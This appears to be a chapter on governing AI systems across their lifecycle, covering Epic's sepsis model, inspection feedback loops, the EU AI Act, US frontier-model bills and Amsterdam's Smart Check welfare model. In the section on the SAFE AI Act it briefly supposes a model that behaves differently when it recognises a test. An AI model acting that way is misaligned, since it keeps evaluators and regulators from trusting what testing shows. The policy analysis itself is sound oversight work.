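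Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

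| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

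The rise in sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic is a better candidate for drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day increased by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained.

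The change in alerts doesn't prove that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the researchers didn't check which alerts were right. A sudden change in the number of alerts is a warning sign that is easy to track, but someone still has to compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

### When inspections follow past finds

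That comparison gets harder when the system influences the outcomes it is judged by. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although they found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after the new version arrived.

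This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data later used to judge or train it. The city's loop is stronger because the city can record an application as improper only if someone inspects it. Suppose that each year the city divides its 500 inspections between the districts in proportion to the number of improper applications found in each the year before, and that inspectors choose applications at random within each district.

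| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections this year | 100 | 400 |
| Improper applications found | 4 | 16 |
| Share of all finds | 20% | 80% |
| Finds per inspection | 4% | 4% |
| Inspections next year | 20% × 500 = 100 | 80% × 500 = 400 |

On average, the figures will stay the same in later years. A manager who looks at total finds will see B ahead by four to one and may take that as proof that B deserves more attention. The manager can spot the mistake by comparing finds per inspection, because an inspection is equally likely to find something in either district.

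Let *R* be the number of inspections in B for each one in A, and let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> be the true rates of improper applications in A and B. Next year's ratio is then *R* × *p*<sub>B</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>A</sub>. If the true rates are equal, the ratio stays where the city started, whether that was 4, 1 or 9.

The rule also responds badly to a real difference. If 5% of applications in A were improper and 4% in B, the ratio of B's inspections to A's would shrink by a fifth each year, from 4 to 3.2 to 2.56. A would first receive more inspections than B at the seventh yearly adjustment, and would eventually receive nearly all of them, although its rate was only one percentage point higher.

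Luck can make things worse. With 100 inspections and a true rate of 4%, the city has about a 1.7% chance (0.96<sup>100</sup>) of finding nothing in district A. Under this rule, it would then send no inspectors there the following year, so it would find nothing again and never go back.

This comparison is fair only if inspectors choose cases at random within each district. The 50 random inspections a year that the city could set aside to improve its training labels would also serve this purpose. With 25 a year in each district, the city would have 125 inspections per district after five years and would have found about five improper applications in each. That would rule out a gap of more than about five percentage points between the districts, but it couldn't distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 5%.

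Random inspections also help to detect drift. Suppose the number of improper applications the model finds falls from 200 a year to 150. Either fewer people are making improper applications or the model is missing more of them, and the city can't tell which from that number alone. If random inspections still find that about 4% of applications are improper, the model has probably got worse. But the city would need more than 50 random inspections a year to find this out quickly.

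### Updates and pre-approved changes

Teams usually fix problems found in monitoring with an update, but the new version may differ from the one that passed the tests. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate stage because they often spread automatically and without manual review, so an attacker can use a trusted channel. Repeating the full approval process for every small change would be safer but slow, as ING's staff found.

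The FDA lets makers of medical devices get some future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Other changes need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if they alter the device's intended use in a major way.

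The city could put a similar plan in its contract. The plan might let the provider retrain the model every year on new inspection results and release it without further approval if it finds at most five fewer improper applications than the approved version on a fixed test. If the plan instead compared each model only with its predecessor, each of ten updates could find five fewer, and the last would find 150 improper applications instead of 200 without breaking the rule.

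Some changes should count as creating a new system, even if they take little work. Under the EU's AI Act, this depends on whether the provider planned for the change in its original assessment and, if not, whether the change affects compliance with the law or alters the system's intended purpose. The number of edited lines is a poor guide. Retraining the benefits model on another year of data changes nearly every number inside it but may leave its purpose and risks the same. Adding an instruction to suspend payments whenever a score exceeds 80 leaves the model unchanged but turns a tool for choosing inspections into one that takes away people's income. The city should return to problem framing before adding that instruction.

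### Switching the system off

The people who run a system can usually withdraw it, as the University of Michigan did when it paused the sepsis alerts. A provider can also withdraw a version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If neither wants to act, someone else needs the legal power to make them. The FDA can order a recall when a medical device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, although manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. Courts can also order an organisation to stop using a system. Ross and Herman reported in 2023 that no regulator monitored the accuracy or fairness of the algorithms that US insurers used to predict nursing-home stays, so patients had to challenge decisions one at a time.

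The city's contract should name someone who can suspend the model immediately and state what evidence would require suspension. The benefits office also needs a way to choose inspections without the model. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study would ideally have tested both versions silently, but they couldn't turn off the alerts because they depended on them for patient care. Old versions can therefore stay in use for a long time. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first sepsis model, three years after the company had released a better one.

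Australia's standard for government AI includes a retirement phase, which the FDA's chart lacks. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies to tell employees, partners and users when a system will shut down, why, and what the alternatives are. For the city, those users might include a housing office that has quietly begun using the benefits scores to decide whose rent to check. If nobody tells that office, its software may fail on the day of the shutdown or, worse, keep using the last scores it received.

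Batzolis and colleagues warn that after the program is shut down, people may be able to extract training data from an old model file, access keys may still work, and an attacker could register the retired model's name on a public site and offer a malicious replacement to anyone whose software still looks for the original. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies to wipe or safely reuse the system's computers and storage, and to disconnect or reconfigure any shared parts.

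AI agents, which can take actions in other software, need more work because each one may have its own memory, tools and permissions. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, describe agents that keep their permissions after their job is done, and propose cancelling an agent's access automatically when it is retired. This approach did better in their simulations, but they assumed the incident and detection rates, so the size of the benefit in a real hospital is unknown.

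Agencies should keep some records after retiring a system, because investigators may need them years later. *Statement 41* tells agencies to keep compliance records for future audits and inquiries, while the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells them to remove or repurpose each agent's logs. An agency that follows both should copy the logs into its permanent records before it clears the agent. The city should also keep a record of its reasons for each inspection, because the developers of a replacement will need it to correct for the old model's choices.

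## Where laws and standards place their controls

So far the city has had to write most of its safeguards into a contract. A contract offers little protection when the provider and the officials who hired it both want a bad system to go ahead, because neither will enforce the terms. Laws and standards can impose some of the same safeguards from outside. They differ in whom they bind, which stage they apply to, what evidence they require and who, if anyone, can stop the work.

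### Voluntary frameworks and government standards

The OECD addresses its AI Recommendation to everyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including organisations that only use the system. The OECD says they should manage risks in every phase and be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system's outputs. Tracing decisions would help the city's auditor most, because a record of the data alone wouldn't show who chose inspectors' flags as the target. The Recommendation also calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, but it doesn't assign that power to anyone. It isn't legally binding, though governments that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

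NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, comes closer to naming a decision-maker. Of its four functions, "govern" covers policies and accountability, "map" covers the setting in which a system will work, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers how the organisation responds to the risks it finds. Under "manage", the organisation should decide whether development or deployment ought to proceed, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that no longer behaves as intended. The organisation operates both controls itself. The 2023 version remains current while NIST revises it.

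ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Batzolis and colleagues match its clauses to parts of the lifecycle: controls on data resources, risk and impact assessment during model building, controls on release and suppliers, then monitoring and corrective action. An organisation can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, not each product. The city's provider could follow its procedures and still train the benefits model on mislabelled records if no procedure required anyone to check the labels. An auditor who finds serious failures can withhold the certificate. The provider could still sell the model, but the city could make a valid certificate a condition of the contract.

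Australia's standard for government AI applies to agencies, which often both commission and use a system. It has more than 40 numbered statements covering the stages from design to decommissioning, and it is unusually thorough about retirement. Its main weakness is that the agency running a system also decides when to stop it. In the Robodebt case, officials in the responsible departments hid the scheme's weak legal basis, so a rule that relied on those departments to police themselves would have achieved little.

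### The EU AI Act

The most detailed duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it is used in an area such as hiring or access to essential services. The city's benefits model would probably count, because it helps a public authority decide who keeps a benefit.

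The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and monitor the system after selling it. Before the sale, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. When a system is high-risk because of its use, the provider usually makes this assessment itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, outside assessors currently handle only the biometric systems in this category, so the provider of the benefits model would assess its own system.

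Providers also have some say in whether the high-risk rules apply to them. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, even if its use is on the high-risk list. It must then document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. An auditor should review that decision early, because the provider saves most of the cost of complying if it finds no significant risk.

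Deployers that are public bodies must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the official text. The city would have to do this before first using the model, describing who could be harmed and what it would do about it. The assessment is the closest the Act comes to making the city reconsider whether to score its applicants, but the city may already have paid for the model by then.

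Unlike the voluntary frameworks, the Act lets an outside regulator, the national market surveillance authority, order a system's withdrawal or recall. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, and recall as taking it out of use. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally has these powers over systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the city bought its chatbot from the company that trained the language model, the AI Office would normally supervise that company. If a local firm built the chatbot on another company's model, the national authority would supervise the firm. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system under the Office's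 supervision, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

The table compares the five.

| | Who must act | Stages with controls | Evidence required | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Anyone with an active role in the lifecycle | Every phase, including retirement | Traceable datasets, processes and decisions | Nobody named |
| NIST framework | Organisations that choose to use it | Every stage, with a decision on whether to proceed | Records of risks, tests and responsibilities | The organisation's own managers |
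| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | The whole lifecycle, with specific controls on data, release and suppliers | Risk and impact assessments, audits, corrective actions | The organisation's own managers; a certifier can only withhold a certificate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, by law | Data to monitoring, with an assessment before sale | Technical documentation, logs, incident reports; a rights assessment by public bodies | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
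| Australia's government standard | Government agencies | Design to decommissioning | Compliance records, notices to staff and users | The agency itself |

### When the EU rules apply

The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because the technical standards and some national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

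| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency for chatbots; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by generative systems already on sale before August |
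| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems listed by use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a provider organises its work. No harmonised standard yet defines an acceptable training dataset.

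If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start in December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives providers a reason to release systems before that date and then avoid significant design changes, even if monitoring shows they are needed. For systems intended for public authorities, the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030, whatever their release date.

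The July amendments also changed two rules that matter to the benefits office. Providers and deployers must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to look for bias when no other data would work. The city could therefore check whether its model singles out a minority, but this provision doesn't require it to.

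### Thirty-three provisions and three handoffs

Rules can cover the same stage in different ways. A decision-shaping rule limits developers' choices, for instance by requiring training data that represents the people a system will judge. An evidence-producing rule requires developers to document, log or report something, such as each score the model gives.

Batzolis and colleagues sorted provisions from the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Act by layer of their lifecycle model and by whether each provision shapes decisions or produces evidence. They counted 33 provisions that belong to particular layers. Of the 11 in the data and model layers, 10 shape decisions. All 22 from the boundary between the model and distribution layers onwards produce evidence.

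The researchers worry about this pattern because they consider the early choices the hardest to reverse. They conclude that an organisation could meet every later requirement without anyone having verified its early decisions. For example, the city's provider could supply a signed declaration, complete logs and a monitoring plan for a model trained on 9,500 unchecked applications.

They also identify three handoffs of responsibility, each of which should come with the right documents. The first, from the people who prepare the data to the people who build the model, should include records of where the data came from, assessments of bias, proof of consent and a summary of the training data. No outside body checks that these are complete before building starts, so a missing note about the city's unchecked applications could easily go unnoticed.

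At the second handoff, the developers pass a finished model to the people who will distribute it. This handoff requires technical documentation, a description of the model and, for a high-risk system in the EU, a formal declaration that the system complies with the law. Batzolis and colleagues consider it the most important of the three handoffs, because the provider formally releases the model here and outside regulators begin to rely on its documents. Anything missing from the documents at this point is also likely to be missing from what the regulator and the city later receive.

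The third handoff is from provider to deployer. The researchers make the deployer responsible for oversight, logging and telling people that they are dealing with AI, while the provider keeps monitoring the product and cooperates when something goes wrong. The EU Act doesn't divide the duties this neatly, because a provider must also meet requirements for logging and oversight when it designs a high-risk system. The provider of the benefits model, for example, has to build it so that a person can oversee it, and the city has to appoint that person.

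### Does enforcement miss the early stages?

The EU Act's penalty articles don't support the strongest claim that Batzolis and colleagues make about the Act, which is that "enforcement is absent" at the data and model layers while the heaviest fines fall later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* requires providers of high-risk systems to meet all the requirements in one section of the Act, which includes the articles on risk management and data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets the fine for breaching Article 16 at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies whether the provider used an unsuitable dataset or failed to write its technical documentation, and the researchers cite this same penalty as evidence of stronger enforcement later on.

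The Act's largest fines, up to 7% of turnover, are for practices it bans outright. Many of these bans apply at the problem-framing stage, since they rule out purposes such as social scoring. One applies to data collection. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists it as the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The bans are missing from the published table of provisions, perhaps because the researchers' model has no stage for problem framing. Including the bans would weaken the claim considerably.

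The newest ban also affects model development. A company may not sell an image generator that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The European Union's examples of suitable steps include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse such requests. A regulator could therefore penalise a company for failing to take reasonable steps during development.

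The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it requires no checkpoint between collecting data and training a model, or between training and testing. A provider of a high-risk system is accountable for those stages once it sells the system, but until then it needn't show anyone its work. Most providers whose systems are high-risk because of their use assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to examine the benefits model's data might be an official responding to a complaint two years later. That official would have a right to see the data, because the Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems.

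For these systems, the Act relies on the threat of a later penalty. How well this works depends on what corrupted the decision. A provider that knowingly cuts corners to save money can weigh the saving against the fine. A developer who has misunderstood the labels doesn't know there is anything to fear, so it would only help if someone examined the data early. Fines may do least against abuse of office. If the deputy mayor has demanded lenient treatment for district A, a fine on the provider punishes the wrong party. Each EU country also decides to what extent authorities can fine public bodies.

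The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula was such a rule. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt therefore needs controls on automated decisions in general.

Batzolis and colleagues accept that other analysts might map some provisions differently, but they expect the main pattern to hold. It probably does, though the near-perfect split between early and late stages partly reflects how they classified the rules. They classify the EU AI Act's article on human oversight as evidence-producing, yet it governs how developers design a system. They also describe the Act's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing, although two of these duties are among the 11 early provisions. If both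 count as evidence-producing, at most nine of the 11 can shape decisions.

Their total also mixes binding law with voluntary guidance. The binding provisions, which come from the EU Act, make up four of the 11 early provisions (about 36%) and nine of the 22 later ones (about 41%), if paired articles such as 16 and 17 count as one entry. These similar shares are little evidence that the law neglects the early stages. A count of provisions is also only a rough guide, since one article backed by a fine can matter more than ten recommendations.

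### Rules for the most capable models

Most of the controls described so far suit a product with a defined purpose, such as choosing which applications to inspect. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and thousands of other companies may build products on it. Governments have therefore begun to write separate rules for the companies that train these models, and some of the newest proposals would involve outsiders before a model is released.

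The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them against deliberate attacks, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for this category. The notification duty can arise before training ends, so it is one of the few duties in the Act that apply during development. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules or for supplying misleading information. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model.

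A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models around the time of release. The company still decides whether to release a model, but the AI Office can compare that decision with the limits the company set. Signing is voluntary, and following the code doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

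California took a similar approach in SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. If a developer of the most capable models has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its own models. The law protects employees who report dangers, which matters because automation tends to leave fewer people in a position to notice abuse. It does not require state approval before a model is released. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company subject to these duties.

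*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies published safety frameworks as a point of emerging consensus in regulating such models. These frameworks make a company's promises public and, in California, enforceable. They are less useful if the promises are vague, because a company can easily comply with them.

Members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals that go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, instead included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy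 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | Status | Who examines the model | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | The provider; the AI Office can investigate | Mostly at or after release | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | At release, with regular summaries of internal risks | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can seek penalties |
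| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Under a federal evaluation scheme, without binding federal safety standards | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which needs approval | Federal government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external use | Commerce Secretary |

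The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would place a control at the end of development by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The requirement is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a released model has a licence. But the approver deals with a finished product and may never learn about the versions the developer rejected. The company may also have used the model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, and will have spent most of its money before anyone outside can object.

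The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them, even internally. With access to the training records, evaluators might find things that no submission would contain, such as an unexplained change to the data or a discarded version with fewer faults. They could also watch a model doing ordinary work, which would help if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

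Evaluators placed inside a company would depend on its staff to explain its systems, and they might hope to work there one day. They could come to see its problems as the company does, as internal auditors can. Their findings would also need to reach someone outside the company, and the SAFE draft gives the Commerce Secretary the power to block a release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills instead leave testing to independent organisations, which would have a reason to be lenient if developers both selected and paid them.

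Either arrangement would also give the government a new power that officials could abuse. A minister who can block a model could delay one company's product to help a rival, or withhold approval until the company changed its model's output about the government. Published reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal to a court would make such abuse harder.

The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into building them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. The EU Act mostly lacks decision-shaping rules like this that an outsider could enforce during development.

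The SAFE draft has one Republican backer. If it became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, so a law passed in January 2027 would not fully apply until the middle of 2028. The White House's SI Force has made a narrower demand with an earlier deadline, giving developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

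## How well stage models fit real systems

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work, but a few organisations have already tried to control an AI system at every stage. Amsterdam did this with a welfare model much like the invented city's, then gave journalists enough material to examine the result.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, officials began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. They hoped investigators would then disturb fewer people and find more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation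 by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. They gave it 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights, and training to stop staff from trusting it too much. One employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make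 the final decision.

Officials also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
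| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict because the two groups' applications were labelled as needing investigation at different rates, about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Part of that difference may be bias, since Amsterdam admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. Officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

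In 2022, the developers ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team also measured the caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens.

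To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not needed it. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the table's last measure.

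### What the live pilot found

In 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications in a live pilot. It flagged more people than caseworkers normally did and was no better at identifying the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Training on such data tends to make a model expect problems too often. Lighthouse Reports thinks the developers could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly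 flagged 40 of the men (5%), a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 49 wrongly flagged women. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time. Chance would be a less plausible explanation if there had been more wrong flags in total.

Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left officials without a current comparison. Amsterdam wanted to know whether the model was better than its caseworkers, and a pilot without a comparison group can't answer that well.

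The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. He later said that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been hard to justify. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the gates work?

One reading is that they did. The developers found a bias before it affected anybody, tried to repair it, and tested the repair on a limited number of people. When the repair failed, someone with authority ended the project. By contrast, Robodebt's officials had doubts from the beginning and let the scheme run for years. Amsterdam also needed a live test, because the corrected model had looked fair on the earlier applications. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the model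 passed the test phase and failed in the real world.

Critics of the project think the important decision was never open to challenge. Officials first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded them to drop some inputs, including age, but it also objected to the aim. In March 2022, before the developers had tested the first model, it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials continued anyway. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

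Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, said officials had used every recommended safeguard on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He suggested they could instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

The two readings concern different decisions. Amsterdam's gates showed well whether Smart Check worked, but none of them gave anyone outside the administration the power to reject its purpose. The Participation Council may still have been wrong about that purpose. The model looked for errors as well as fraud, and if it had reduced investigations as planned, some welfare recipients would have benefited. Ending the project also returned applicants to caseworkers whom Amsterdam's own analysis had found biased. But no elected body had to weigh these arguments before the developers spent two more years on the model.

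### Acting early or acting late

Amsterdam could have dropped Smart Check in 2021 at little cost, but nobody knew then how it would perform. By the end of 2023, officials knew much more but had spent over half a million euros. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. People can easily change a technology early on, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see them, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", in the words quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025).

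The dilemma gets worse when companies release AI products faster than governments can write rules. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the pacing problem and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide release. Late control also can't undo every effect of a system, however much money is spent. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a system's effects can outlast it, because staff keep using its categories and its outputs remain in the organisation's records. For example, if Amsterdam doesn't mark which investigations Smart Check prompted, a future model could be trained on them as if caseworkers had chosen them.

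Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to do this: keep rules flexible enough to change as knowledge improves, or try to predict a technology's effects early. A limited pilot combines both, since it produces some of the missing knowledge while the organisation can still withdraw.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes matching each duty to what people can know at the time. Paz, an engineering researcher in Argentina, developed the idea while studying why students drop out of university. A model that uses first-year grades may predict dropout well, but it can't help a university on the day a student enrols, because the grades don't exist yet. Paz thinks AI regulators make a similar mistake when they classify a system's risk before release as if they already knew how people would use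 it. The proposal divides the lifecycle into four stages, each with its own information. Applied to Smart Check, it might look like this:

| Stage | What Amsterdam could know | A duty to match |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The labels were subjective, and the training cases were unlike ordinary applications | Justify the aim and correct the mismatch |
| Deployment | The threshold, the staff's instructions and who would be scored | State in advance which results would end the pilot |
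| Operation | Whom the model wrongly flagged | Compare it with caseworkers, then repair or stop it |
| Ecosystem | Other Dutch authorities' experience with similar models | Share results so that others don't repeat the mistake |

A rule based on what officials could know would have made one of Amsterdam's public statements harder to defend. Before the pilot, the city stated in the register that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally, based on results from earlier tests. The rule would have required officials to present this as a forecast and say when they would check it.

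Paz calls the scheme an architectural template, and nobody has tested it on AI regulation. An organisation could also use it as an excuse not to discuss effects at the design stage, by claiming that they can't be known yet. But officials can judge whether an aim is acceptable before they know how well a model will serve it. The Participation Council's argument about proportionality, for example, did not depend on pilot data.

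### One model with many buyers

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so one administration was responsible for every stage. Few deployers are in that position. A company may train one base model, hundreds of firms may build products on it, and thousands of organisations may buy those products. A diagram that runs from planning to retirement shows only one path through this network.

Faults in a shared model can be hard for any single buyer to see. Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000, a base model wrongly tells someone that they can't appeal. A benefits office whose chatbot handles 5,000 conversations a year would encounter the fault about once every two years, and would probably treat it as a fluke. Across 300 such offices, it would happen about 150 times a year. Paz similarly criticizes the EU AI Act's risk categories, because a system with a low risk rating that contributes to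 many high-risk decisions may do more damage than a high-risk system that works alone.

Stage models can describe a product built on another organisation's base model if each organisation has its own lifecycle and the lifecycles connect. The base model's release then becomes an input to the product maker's building stage, where the OECD's 2024 text already includes adapting existing models. The organisations also need duties to share information. Deployers have to report incidents to someone who can combine the reports, and the base model's provider has to warn everyone downstream before an update, because the update may invalidate all their tests.

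Most lifecycle models also assume that the deployer helped shape the system. A public comment to NIST, *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, points out that this assumption suits a benefits system that a buyer commissions and develops with a supplier, but not a finished product such as a background-check service. For finished products, it asks NIST to add a procurement stage, which includes demonstrations, independent security audits and contract terms, and then a separate deployment stage, in which the buyer pilots the product and trains staff. It also proposes stages for managing incidents and handling grievances.

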